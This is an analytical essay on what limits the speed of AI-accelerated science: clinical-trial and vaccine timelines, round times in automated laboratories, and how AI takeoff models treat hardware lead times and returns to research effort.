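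The American government is trying to shorten these waits in several ways. The FDA says companies often prepare more manufacturing data than a first trial requires, and leaving out the excess can save 6 to 12 months (*Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development*, June 2026). In September it launched a pilot that pairs drugmakers with research institutions to get medicines into human testing sooner (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*). A separate five-year programme will fund trials that merge the phases and analyse data as they arrive. Its manager sees "no reason" why it couldn't halve the timeline (Owens, 2026, *HHS launches project to speed up clinical trials*), but the programme has only just begun.

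### The COVID-19 vaccines

During the COVID-19 pandemic, people had enough money and a strong enough reason to hurry that they removed much of the usual wait for a vaccine. Developing a vaccine normally takes about ten years or longer, according to the US Government Accountability Office. Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine took 11 months from the choice of its genetic sequence to authorisation.

| Date in 2020 | Event | Time since sequence choice |
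|---|---|---|
| 13 January | Moderna and government scientists finalise the sequence | 0 |
| 16 March | First volunteer receives the vaccine in phase 1 | 63 days |
| May | Phase 2 begins | About 4 months |
| July | Phase 3 begins | About 6 months |
| 18 December | Emergency authorisation in the United States | 340 days |

The scientists settled on the sequence two days after China shared the virus's genome, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*. Choosing it instantly would have saved two days out of 340. They could choose so quickly because earlier research on related viruses, SARS and MERS, had already identified the best target, as *How manufacturing won or lost the COVID-19 vaccine race* explains, and the 11 months don't include those years of work.

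Most of the time saved on COVID-19 vaccines came from running steps in parallel. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) found that developers overlapped some trial phases with each other and with animal studies. Companies also built up manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked, and would have lost the money if the trials had failed. Regulators and funders accepted more risk too. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* reports that the institute running Moderna's phase 1 trial argued that the danger of delay outweighed the risk to healthy volunteers.

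Recruitment was very fast. Pfizer and BioNTech, which developed a similar vaccine, enrolled 43,448 people between 27 July and 14 November, according to *RNA-Based COVID-19 vaccine candidates with clinical phase trials in progress*. That is almost 400 a day. Moderna enrolled about 30,000 people at 99 centres.

The trials still had to wait for people to catch the virus. Moderna's result rested on 196 cases, 185 in the placebo group and 11 among the vaccinated, according to *nSARS-CoV-2 and COVID-19 Pandemic*. The two groups were the same size, so the vaccine's efficacy was about

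1 − 11/185 ≈ 94%

If the virus had been spreading a tenth as fast, the trial would have needed roughly ten times as many people, or ten times as long, to collect the same number of cases. Researchers can avoid this wait by deliberately infecting volunteers, but that exposes healthy people to the disease.

Participants also received their two doses 28 days apart, and the safety data covered a median of two months after the second. Together these steps took about three months, and more money or volunteers could not have shortened them without changing the dosing or accepting less safety data. Three months was about a quarter of Moderna's 340 days, compared with 2.5% of a ten-year project.

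Researchers did some of the follow-up after the authorisation instead of before it. About 29,000 people continued into the next part of Moderna's trial, according to *Long-term safety and effectiveness of mRNA-1273 vaccine in adults*. More than 12,600 of them had received the placebo and now took the vaccine. With most of the placebo group vaccinated, researchers could no longer compare it with the original vaccine group over several years.

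## How much have automated laboratories shortened these rounds?

At the University of Illinois, robots and AI complete a round of enzyme engineering in seven days. A round done by hand, such as the PET example of 18 working days, takes about 25 days including weekends. Most other laboratory speedups are harder to measure, because automated laboratories more often publish how many experiments they run than how long a round takes.

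The Illinois system is a self-driving laboratory. Software chooses the experiments, robots carry them out, and the software uses the results to choose the next ones. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), researchers have built such laboratories for chemistry, materials and protein engineering, and increasingly use language models to connect scientists with equipment.

### Three ways to save time

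A self-driving laboratory can shorten a project by cutting the idle time in each round or by needing fewer rounds. It can also run more experiments in each round, but that shortens the project only if it reduces the number of rounds.

Throughput figures are impressive but easy to mistake for evidence of shorter rounds. The drug company Recursion can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*. Each experiment is one tiny well on a 1,536-well plate, so this comes to about 1,400 plates a week. The figure doesn't measure how long the cells in each well need to respond.

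Robots save time most directly by removing idle hours. People who work 40 hours a week leave the equipment unattended for the other 128. An experiment with 40 hours of steps that can run without a break takes a working week by hand, but less than two days with robots working around the clock. The saving is smaller in biology, because cells already grow overnight while the staff are at home.

A laboratory has to choose its experiments well to need fewer rounds. Researchers traditionally test one set of conditions at a time, guided by experience and intuition, according to a Berkeley Lab (2025) article about its own automated system. This is slow when there are many conditions to adjust. Five conditions with ten possible values each give 100,000 combinations.

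The self-driving laboratory in *Optimized Machine Learning for Autonomous Enzymatic Reaction Intensification in a Self‐Driving Lab* searches a space of five conditions with Bayesian optimisation. After each result, the software predicts how well the untested combinations would work and how uncertain each prediction is. It then tries the combination with the highest expected improvement, which is

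expected improvement = average of max(0, result − best result so far)

Suppose the best yield so far is 80%. One recipe would certainly give 82%, so its expected improvement is two percentage points. Another has an even chance of giving 50% or 90%, so its expected improvement is half of ten, or five points. The software chooses the second recipe, even though its average yield is only 70%, because a failure uses up only one experiment. The laboratory used this method to find the best conditions for several combinations of enzyme and starting material in a small number of experiments.

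### Three projects compared

Singh, Lane and colleagues obtained the Illinois results using a robotic laboratory called iBioFAB (*A generalized platform for artificial intelligence-powered autonomous enzyme engineering*). Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to robots at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks in Boston (*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*). Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues used AI agents built by the research organisation FutureHouse to look for a drug against a common cause of blindness, while people did the laboratory work (*Robin*, 2025).

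| Project | Rounds | Experiments per round | Elapsed time | Average time per round | Work left to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iBioFAB | 4 | 180 enzyme variants, then 90 | 4 weeks | 7 days | Developing the test, purifying the best variants |
| GPT-5 and Ginkgo, first half | 3 | 1,656–7,502 mixtures | 4 months | About 40 days | Preparing and loading materials, writing the robots' protocols |
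| GPT-5 and Ginkgo, second half | 3 | 3,211–7,809 mixtures | 2 months | About 20 days | The same |
| Robin | 3 | 1–10 treatments | 2.5 months, including building Robin | At most 25 days | All the laboratory work |

None of the three timed a human team on the same task, so any comparison with manual work is indirect.

### Seven days for an enzyme

Singh and colleagues improved two enzymes, one of which helps animals absorb phosphate from their feed. A language model trained on natural protein sequences and a model that compares related proteins chose 180 variants for the first round, each with a single change, and the robots built and tested them. A simpler model then learned from the results and chose 90 variants for each later round, usually adding one more change each time. After four rounds, the feed enzyme was 26 times as active as its natural version at near-neutral pH, and the other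 enzyme was 16 times as active as its natural version.

Four seven-day rounds take up the full four weeks, so the robots must have had almost no idle time between rounds. Each round was about 3.6 times faster than the 25 days in the PET example.

Much of that came from changing the method. In the PET example, the team waits four days for DNA and another day for a sequencing service to check the genes. The Illinois team made each new variant by adding one change to an enzyme gene it had already built. It could usually do this with short pieces of DNA it already had, so it seldom had to order more between rounds. Its copying method was also right about 95% of the time, so it could skip the sequencing check and accept a few faulty variants.

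Seven days is about as long as the physical processing alone takes in the PET example. The robots eliminated most of the time spent on thinking, queueing and delivery. The slow part that remains is growing bacteria, first to copy the DNA and then, in a second strain, to make the enzyme.

The software may have saved rounds as well. In the third round, the team also tested 36 variants of one enzyme that built on the best result of the second round, which is the usual approach in enzyme engineering. Only 11% of them were significantly better than the best single change, compared with 82% of the 90 variants that the model chose. A team that followed the usual approach might have needed at least one more round. The model's predictions matched the measured activities only loosely, but in each round some of its choices were much better than any earlier variant.

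The number of rounds a project needs also depends on how much improvement its managers want. In the quick test that the robots used, the best version of the feed enzyme was 2.6 times as active as the natural one after one round, 7.5 times after two, 9 times after three and 11.1 times after four. Stopping after two rounds, or two weeks, would have given up a third of the final activity. Gains don't always shrink this quickly. *Artificial intelligence and automation in enzyme engineering* describes a system that improved a DNA-copying enzyme over three autonomous rounds, in which the share of successful variants rose from about 60% to 65% and then 70%.

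### A one-day experiment in a 20-day round

GPT-5's task was to make a protein more cheaply in cell-free reactions by adjusting the mixture of cell extract, DNA, salts, sugars and other ingredients. It designed 78 mixtures per plate, with four copies of each. Ginkgo's robots combined the ingredients, kept the plates warm for about 20 hours and measured how much of a fluorescent test protein each mixture had made. GPT-5 then analysed the results and designed the next round.

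The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 for the best published recipe. The project tested 480 plates in six rounds, and Smith and colleagues believe it could not have done this as quickly without an AI-driven laboratory.

Even in the faster half of the project, the 20 hours of incubation took up only about 4% of the average round. The three rounds used 238 plates in two months, or about four a day. Since each incubated for 20 hours, an average of just over three of the project's plates were incubating at any time.

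Smith and colleagues don't say what took up the other 19 days, but they describe plenty of work done by people. Staff changed some stock solutions so the robots could dispense them accurately. They also bought ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested, redesigned the DNA, improved the cell extract and retested the best mixtures by hand in small tubes. These jobs probably took longer than the thinking or the incubation. Most of the changes came in the first half of the project, which may be why the later rounds took half as long.

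If everything except the experiment took one day, a round would take about two days and the laboratory could complete 30 rounds in two months instead of three. To do this, it would have to use smaller rounds or prepare materials much faster.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) emphasises that GPT-5 needed only three rounds to beat the published recipe once it had a computer, a web browser and the relevant papers. This suggests better information can replace rounds of experiments, but the project doesn't show how many rounds each change saved, because the team gave GPT-5 these tools at the same time as the better DNA and cell extract. One of the papers also contained the recipe GPT-5 had to beat.

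### When people do the laboratory work

Robin automated the planning and analysis, but people ran the experiments. It reviewed about 550 papers on dry age-related macular degeneration, in which cells at the back of the eye stop working properly. It suggested helping these cells to clear away debris and ranked 30 existing drugs that might do so. Researchers tested the top five, and Robin analysed the data. It then proposed measuring how the most promising drug changed the cells' gene activity, as well as testing more drugs. The best of the ten drugs the researchers tested next was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

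The test itself is short. Cells spend an hour with the drug and another three hours with tiny beads, and a machine then measures how many beads they have swallowed. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) report in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* that the whole project took 2.5 months, from the idea for Robin to submitting the paper. That allows at most 25 days per experiment for the three experiments. Some of that time went on writing Robin's software and the paper, so the rounds were shorter, but nobody has published their length.

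Robin might save more time before the first experiment than during it. Ghareeb and colleagues list existing drugs whose new uses were discovered 5 to 22 years after the main insights were published. An AI system that reads all the literature could remove some of these delays, which are far longer than any round of laboratory work. However, the examples were chosen to make that point, and it is easy to identify the one old paper that mattered in hindsight.

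The AI's analysis also needed checking. Robin calculated that ripasudil increased the cells' uptake of beads 7.5-fold. A human analysis also favoured the drug, but found an increase of only 1.75-fold. Robin can run the same analysis ten times and look for a consensus, which reduces the effect of random differences between runs but won't help if every run makes the same mistake. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that reliable results still depend heavily on instructions written by experts.

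Some critics said the discovery was obvious in retrospect. According to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, FutureHouse replied that it knew of no one else who had proposed this type of drug for the disease. It agreed that the drug needs further validation and that the idea wasn't a bold leap like those AI has made in the game of Go. FutureHouse announced the result on 20 May 2025, and by 19 May 2026 the paper had appeared in *Nature* with tests in human eye cells. Publication took nearly five times as long as the original project, although researchers may have spent part of that year on more experiments.

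### The A-Lab's disputed materials

Materials research can feed back into AI more directly than biology, because new generations of chips often need new metals and insulators. The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, mixes powders, bakes them in furnaces and examines the products with X-rays. Its software then selects the next experiment.

Scientific American reports that the A-Lab now works through rounds at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, but doesn't give the time for either. At that ratio, a three-month wait would shrink to 22 hours. But the figure may partly reflect how many samples the lab processes per day, rather than how long each round takes. Berkeley Lab's *Meet the Autonomous Lab of the Future* (2023) reported that eight furnaces handled 100 to 200 samples a day. If each sample bakes for three hours, eight furnaces holding one sample each can finish at most 64 a day,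 so they would have to heat several together to reach the reported number. A human researcher can also put several samples in a furnace.

The A-Lab's best-known result is in dispute. In 2023 its builders reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, or about 2.4 a day. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were really new and whether the data supported the claims, and the journal's version now carries a correction. The dispute also matters for speed, because software that misidentifies a product chooses the next experiment based on a wrong result, and the laboratory may spend several fast rounds following up the error.

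Better instruments and software could reduce this problem. The A-Lab is installing a furnace system that follows the reaction as it happens, where researchers previously saw only the ingredients and the final product. Periodic Labs, a start-up founded by a former head of post-training at OpenAI and a former leader of DeepMind's materials research, released a model in September 2026 that interprets X-ray patterns. 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026) reports that Periodic trained the model on data from its own laboratory and that the model beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test Periodic designed. Faster and more accurate readings would shorten the analysis and might prevent some wasted rounds, but they would not shorten the time each powder takes to bake.

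Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, thinks that speed also changes how scientists work. People who get answers quickly "tend to ask different questions", he told Scientific American, while those who wait three months lose interest. If he is right, faster rounds could lead scientists to run better experiments.

### Supplies, breakdowns and shared machines

Robots use up materials much faster than people do. Smith and colleagues say that an autonomous laboratory spends more on ingredients and disposable equipment than on staff. GPT-5 suggested several enzymes that might have made the mixtures cheaper, but the team couldn't buy most of them.

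Customers of a remote-controlled laboratory also have to share its machines. When Ginkgo's laboratory was busy, some plates stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours instead of 20. Waiting can change the result as well as delay it, because the protein-making reactions may continue in the meantime. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (2025) argues that most autonomous systems can't yet coordinate several users with different goals. The system it presents, AutoDNA, checks what each instrument is doing and adjusts the procedure accordingly.

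As rounds get shorter, a breakdown takes up a larger share of each one. When a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out at the A-Lab, the robots often can't recover by themselves, and a graduate student gets an alert in the middle of the night. If the robots stop at 11 p.m. and nobody can fix the problem until 8 a.m., the laboratory loses nine hours, which is about 5% of a seven-day round but about 40% of a 22-hour one.

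Mistakes in the designs seem to be a smaller problem, at least when software checks them first. Ginkgo's system rejected any design its robots couldn't make, so the team asked GPT-5 for twice as many as it needed. Only two of the 480 plates the robots made had fundamental flaws. In one, GPT-5 made a unit conversion error, and every well contained only two kinds of sugar.

### Tests that mislead

An automated laboratory needs a test that robots can repeat hundreds of times, and the easiest test to automate may not measure what matters. The reactions in Ginkgo's plates are very small and get little oxygen, so they make much less protein than the same mixtures do in tubes. Of the six best mixtures, the one that made the most protein in the plates came fifth in the tubes, and the one that made the least in the plates was the cheapest per gram in the tubes. The plate measurements varied a lot,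 so some of this disagreement may be chance, but people had to do the slower tube test to find the cheapest mixture.

A mixture that suits one protein may also fail with others. When the team tried one of its best mixtures on 12 other proteins, only six appeared clearly in a standard test, though a more sensitive method detected nine.

Singh and colleagues had a similar surprise. During testing, they had added a mixture of chemicals to stop other enzymes from breaking down the feed enzyme. After purification, the best variants were highly active only if one of those chemicals was present. Over four rounds, the system had adapted the enzyme to the test as well as to its intended use. A week or two of early testing under realistic conditions might have helped more than another fast round.

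### What robots can't do yet

In Ginkgo's project, GPT-5 could choose what went into each well but not what the robots did with the plate, because people had written all the protocols. Smith and colleagues say this was deliberate, so that GPT-5 would work on the biology instead of debugging. Robin produced outlines of its experiments rather than instructions that a technician or robot could follow exactly. Errors matter more when an AI system writes the instructions, because a wrong command can damage equipment or waste scarce materials.

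Most of the successes are also in narrow tasks with a single number to improve, such as an enzyme's activity or the cost of a gram of protein. *High-throughput yeast engineering in biofoundries* describes engineering whole cells as the next step. Each round will probably take longer, because the team has to wait for the altered cells to grow and then check that their other necessary functions still work.

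The people building automated laboratories expect rapid progress. Jason Kelly, Ginkgo's chief executive, told Scientific American that his laboratory is roughly where Waymo's self-driving cars were five years ago. Smith and colleagues expect autonomous experiments to replace more and more traditional laboratory work within a few years. Andrew Beam, chief technology officer of the start-up Lila Sciences, is less interested in throughput and argues that most Nobel-level discoveries are "intelligence-limited". Lila says it developed an experimental cancer therapy for about 1% of what the leading programme spent, though this figure compares spending rather than time.

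Drug companies still report much smaller gains than the A-Lab's factor of 100. In March 2026, the Swiss company Roche said AI had helped it develop a cancer drug candidate 25% faster than with conventional methods. If that means it took a quarter less time, the speedup was a factor of about 1.3.

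## Which of these delays do takeoff models include, and with what values?

Takeoff models estimate how quickly AI could go from automating AI research to far exceeding human experts. They mostly leave out biology and differ mainly in how they treat hardware. AI research runs on chips, buildings and electricity, so a delay in supplying any of them can slow the improvement of AI. The research seldom needs a new enzyme or drug, so doubling the length of every clinical trial would probably not delay the next language model.

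Biology could still affect the loop indirectly, through data or money. Forethought, a research organisation, counts data from physical experiments among the slowest inputs to AI software, though it doubts that they contribute much to progress overall. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) describes an economy in which higher output pays for more research. In such an economy, a successful drug would eventually help to pay for chips, but clinical development takes about ten years, longer than most of the takeoffs discussed below.

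The delays in biology matter more for what people can do with better AI. Chan and colleagues point out that even AI far more capable than people might not speed up other technologies much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. They also worry that the delays are uneven. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make a vaccine and give it to each person.

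### Three loops and their delays

In 2025 Forethought gave each of its three loops a typical delay and rough odds that progress would accelerate once AI had automated the work.

| Loop | Work that AI automates | Main delay | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research and engineering | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | Trillionfold |
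| Chip technology | Research and design at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Many months to bring the technology into fabs and make a stock of chips | 65% | Millionfold |
| Chip production | Building and running fabs, including the physical work | Years to build new fabs | 80% | 100,000-fold on Earth |

A loop accelerates if doubling the effort that goes into it more than doubles what comes out, because each doubling then takes less time than the last. The slower loops, chip production and chip technology, are more likely to meet this condition than the software loop. In chip production, twice as many robots could build roughly twice as many robots and fabs, and any improvement in the robots would push the return above that. In chip technology, each doubling of all research inputs has historically produced about five doublings of computing speed per dollar, though the return to thinking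 alone would be lower. The software estimate is much closer to the threshold of one, at 1.2 doublings for each doubling of thinking, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at 75% for the software and chip technology loops together, and at 90% for all three. These estimates exclude regulation, conflict and other human obstacles. They also don't measure speed, because a loop can accelerate and still take years to complete its first few rounds.

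"Many months" is a reasonable estimate of how long a new chip design takes after tape-out. For Jalapeño, OpenAI planned 13 months from tape-out to first deployment and about 25 to volume production. Forethought adds that factories can often start printing a new design without delay, which looks optimistic because TSMC's customers have to pay for their slots about six months ahead. Research on manufacturing itself is slower still. TSMC takes five to seven years to develop and ramp up a new process, which is as long as the delays in the chip production loop.

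Forethought acknowledges this spread and gives two reasons why a loop need not move at the speed of its slowest part. AI would automate the quick parts first, and the resulting progress could speed up the slow ones. The slow parts may also contribute little to overall progress. Basic materials science, for example, can take a very long time to improve chips, but Forethought thinks chip design and better fab equipment contribute more.

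The delays matter most if software can't accelerate by itself. In Forethought's "gradual" scenario, AI progress starts at about its 2020–2024 pace and accelerates only as AI and robots expand chip production. In the "bumpy" scenario, software quickly improves about a thousandfold and then slows down, and further rapid progress has to wait for hardware. In the "rapid" scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI shortens the hardware delays before software reaches its limits. Forethought finds all three fairly plausible and says the first two have received little attention.

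### One more year for each tenfold increase

The more computing power a company wants, the longer it has to wait. It can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but a large enough order requires new buildings and eventually new fabs. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated the lead time for each stage, measured roughly from planning a project to deploying the resulting AI model. The last column compares these estimates with some of the evidence from earlier sections, which often uses a later starting point.

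| What the company has to do | Investment in computing | Epoch's lead time (2025) | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 | Under a month from announcement to access, Anthropic at Colossus 1 (2026) |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months | – |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years | 16 months from land clearing to operation, Abilene Building 1 (2024–2025) |
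| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years | 13–29 months from first work to one gigawatt, three sites (2024–2026) |
| Upgrade a fab substantially | $30 billion | 2 years | 3–9 months to raise 3-nanometre output by 20% (TrendForce forecast, 2026) |
| Build an advanced fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years | 3–5 years from construction to full output (Wei, 2026) |

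The comparisons are mostly at or below Epoch's figures, partly because construction begins after a company has found land, power and money. At New Carlisle, for instance, a gigawatt of capacity took 25 months from the first visible work but more than three years from the start of the site search.

Epoch summarises its table as one additional year of lead time for each tenfold increase in computing. The table supports that rule, since the investment grows about 1,700-fold (3.2 factors of ten) between buying chips and building a fab, and the lead time grows by about four years. Elsewhere Epoch suggests that the true increase might be four months for each factor of ten instead of eight, but neither figure matches its rule of a year.

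The rule has a large effect on long-range forecasts. Epoch estimated that OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing in mid-2025, and that this stock was growing 2.2-fold a year. A trillion-dollar cluster would be about 67 times as large, so at that rate OpenAI would need

ln 67 / ln 2.2 ≈ 5.3 years

and would have it in late 2030. Epoch calculates that longer lead times would delay it to around 2035.

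A single delay can't account for that difference. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 1.8 tenfold increases, so adding one year for each would move the date only to 2032. Epoch attributes the difference to delays that accumulate. Investors don't want to commit a trillion dollars before they know whether AI will earn it back, so they pay for one expansion, wait for the results and then decide on the next. When each expansion takes longer, all the following ones start later.

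One simple way to reproduce Epoch's date is to assume that growth slows in proportion to the lead time. The time needed is then

years = 2.9 × (n + n² / 2L)

where 2.9 is the number of years that a tenfold increase takes at the original pace, n is the number of tenfold increases and L is the lead time at the start, in years. With n = 1.8 and L = 1, the answer is about ten years, which leads to 2035. But a $15 billion investment already belongs among the very large data centres in Epoch's table, where lead times are two to three years. Starting from two years gives early 2033, because one extra year slows a two-year process by a smaller proportion. The result therefore depends on how long the first expansion takes as well as on the rule.

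### What has happened to computing power since

Computing power showed no obvious slowdown in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in 2024 and again in 2025. Because chips also became more efficient, its computing power grew about fourfold each year. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, cites a similar longer trend, with the stock doubling every seven months since 2022, or growing about 3.3-fold a year.

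This is a weak test of the rule. Epoch's 2.2-fold baseline is for spending, whereas the newer figures are for power and computing, and a dollar buys more computing each year. The rule also predicts very little slowdown at first. With a one-year starting lead time, the formula above gives growth of about 2.0-fold in the first year instead of 2.2-fold, too small a difference to detect in estimates this rough. Most of the predicted delay comes later, once companies have filled the existing fabs.

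The faster growth casts doubt on the 2035 date. If OpenAI's spending grew as fast as its data-centre power, threefold a year, it would reach a trillion dollars in 2029 if lead times did not lengthen. With the same one-year starting lead time, lengthening by the same rule, it would get there in late 2032.

Slower growth in computing could still delay later AI progress by several years. In the forecast by Whitfill and colleagues, computing grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. The slowdown adds four years to the time before AI can complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability, and seven years for 80% reliability, because AI is further from the 80% milestone when the slowdown begins.

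### How the models treat hardware

A takeoff model can fix the growth of computing power in advance or make it depend on what AI discovers. If growth depends on discoveries, the model also needs a delay between a discovery and the chips that use it, because otherwise a better chip design would add computing power almost immediately.

Tom Davidson's compute-centric model, published in 2023, lets AI speed up hardware research as well as software research. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson divided both kinds of research into many tasks and estimated how many times more effective compute AI would need to automate all of them than to automate 20%. Because this gap is a ratio rather than a number of months, the length of takeoff depends on how fast software and hardware improve in the meantime. With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted artificial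 general intelligence, or AI that can do almost any intellectual work as well as people, in 2040. Newer data on computing and algorithms bring that forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

GATE, an economic model from Epoch AI, uses a similar method and gives 2034 with its median settings. Epoch AI acknowledges that GATE doesn't "very explicitly" include delays from steps that must happen in sequence. This may help explain one of the model's stranger results, that the best policy would be to invest $25 trillion in AI immediately. Spending that much at once makes more sense if the money quickly turns into working chips, but in practice much of it would sit unused until fabs and power connections were ready.

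The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, by contrast uses a model that takes the supply of computing from forecasts made in advance and leaves out any effect of AI on chip research or production. According to a comment on the group's blog, growth in computing power slows over time in these forecasts. The latest version of the model, described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), still leaves out the automation of hardware research and uses the same computing forecasts as in December 2025. One of the forecasters, Brendan, now expects more investment than those forecasts assume.

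The update adds one delay from the software loop. It simulates the training run needed before a better algorithm can improve the AI researchers, whereas earlier versions treated the improvement as immediate. This change makes the modelled takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. The forecasters say they may have missed other steps of this kind.

They also correct the results by hand. Brendan thinks that automated hardware research would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely, so he caps each simulated takeoff at two, five or ten years, or leaves it uncapped, with equal probability. To allow for delays that nobody has thought of, he also gives each simulation a 25% chance of a six-month minimum. Only the caps account for automated hardware research, so modelling it properly would mainly shorten the longest takeoffs. But a two-year cap is hard to justify by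 better chip designs alone, because a design started on the first day would take 34 months to reach volume production on Jalapeño's schedule.

Davidson and colleagues let hardware respond to both research and investment. They connect research in different parts of the economy, so that better chips help software researchers, better software helps chip designers, and higher output pays for more of both. They call growth explosive when these connections are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In one simulation, complete automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere led within six years to a singularity, meaning growth without limit in a finite time.

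According to Davidson and colleagues, whether growth becomes explosive in this model depends on only three things: labour's share of the economy, the strength of diminishing returns in each technology, and the share of tasks that AI has automated. The time needed to build a fab isn't one of them. Automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth, and automating a hardware research task would have about ten times the effect of automating a task in ordinary production. A long wait for chips doesn't change these thresholds, but it could easily change the six years, since that is only enough time for two chips in a row on Jalapeño's 34-month schedule. Davidson and colleagues also list physical limits on building computing power among the things that will determine the pace.

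Some analyses leave hardware out altogether. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists a separate hardware sector as future work. Whitfill and colleagues fix the growth of computing in advance and assume that new computing power improves AI instantly, though they acknowledge that training a model takes time.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, offers the simplest model with a fixed calendar. Gan's takeoff starts with an Automated Coder, an AI that automates machine-learning engineering, and ends with AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. Capability F rises from 0 to 1 between the two, at the rate

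dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)

K is total computing power, x is the share used for capability research, and φ(F) is how productive a given amount of computing is when AI of capability F does the research. Because of the square root, quadrupling the research computing only doubles the pace. Gan assumes that φ rises tenfold over the takeoff and that K doubles every six months regardless of what AI discovers.

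*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) sets the length of the takeoff at 18 months to match a worked example by the AI Futures Project. It uses the same figures as that example, which give eight times as much computing at the end of the takeoff as at the start. These figures are assumptions for a scenario rather than measurements.

| Model | Growth of computing power | Main parameter | Result |
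|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2023) | Responds to hardware research | Effective compute needed to go from 20% to 100% automation | General intelligence in 2040 (original settings) |
| GATE | Responds to investment and hardware research, without explicit serial delays | The same gap | General intelligence in 2034 (median settings) |
| *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* | Fixed in advance | Time to train the leading model | Slower takeoff than in the 2025 version |
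| Davidson and colleagues | Responds to investment and hardware research | 5% automation outside software | Singularity within 6 years |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Fixed in advance | OpenAI's spending projections | Month-long tasks in 2033 (50% reliability) |
| Gan | Fixed in advance | Doubling every 6 months | 18-month takeoff (assumed) |

### Returns to research effort

If a company had to make do with its existing chips, progress would depend on how much AI researchers can achieve through software alone. Economists summarise this with the returns to research effort, r. When research effort doubles, software quality eventually improves by r doublings. Chan and colleagues derive it from

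dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is the quality of the software and E is the research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much additional researchers speed up progress, and β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find. The returns to research effort are r = λ/β.

Once AI does all the research, better software also means more or better researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). If r is below 1, progress slows as ideas get harder to find. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady rate, and if r is above 1, it accelerates. It can't accelerate forever, because r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits.

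Chan and colleagues report central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research, from work by Ho and Whitfill. Averaged across the fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

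The result changes a lot within the range of central estimates. The table uses the same method and keeps β at 1.01.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | Never |
| 1.2 | 87% | 31 months |
| 1.4 | 76% | 17 months |
| 1.9 | 53% | 9 months |

At the low end, a chip designed after full automation could be in use before software progress became ten times faster. At the high end, it would come into use more than a year after software progress reached that speed.

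The true value could also lie outside this range. The 90% intervals for the three fields are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so two of them include values at which progress slows down. The estimates come from years in which computing power grew very quickly, and some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from more chips. Counting the people who wrote papers in a field is also a crude measure of research effort. But the estimates mostly leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, so r could be higher.

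The average value of λ, 1.40, may also be too high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster. Trammell argues that doubling everything that goes into research may not even double its pace, because two teams may make the same discovery, and the second adds almost nothing. If doubling the researchers only doubled the pace, λ would be 1. With β unchanged, r would be 0.99, and progress would not accelerate.

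None of these times includes a wait for training. Suppose each doubling of software quality required a new model that took three months to train. The first two doublings would still take about 4.5 and 3.4 months, but later ones would each take three months instead of getting shorter. Nine doublings would take 29 months rather than 17, and progress would never be more than 1.5 times as fast as today. The delay would matter much less if one training run could include several doublings, or if researchers could keep improving an existing model.

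### A chip that arrives after takeoff

Hardware lead times matter only if takeoff lasts long enough for new hardware to arrive. If an AI system wrote the first code for a new chip on the first day of an 18-month takeoff and kept to Jalapeño's schedule, the chip would first be deployed 22 months later, four months after takeoff ended.

| Project begun on day one | Ready after | In an 18-month takeoff | In a 36-month takeoff |
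|---|---|---|---|
| New chip, first deployment | 22 months | 4 months too late | 14 months of use |
| New chip, volume production | 34 months | 16 months too late | 2 months of use |
| Instantly designed chip, first deployment | 13 months | 5 months of use | 23 months of use |
| Instantly designed chip, volume production | 25 months | 7 months too late | 11 months of use |
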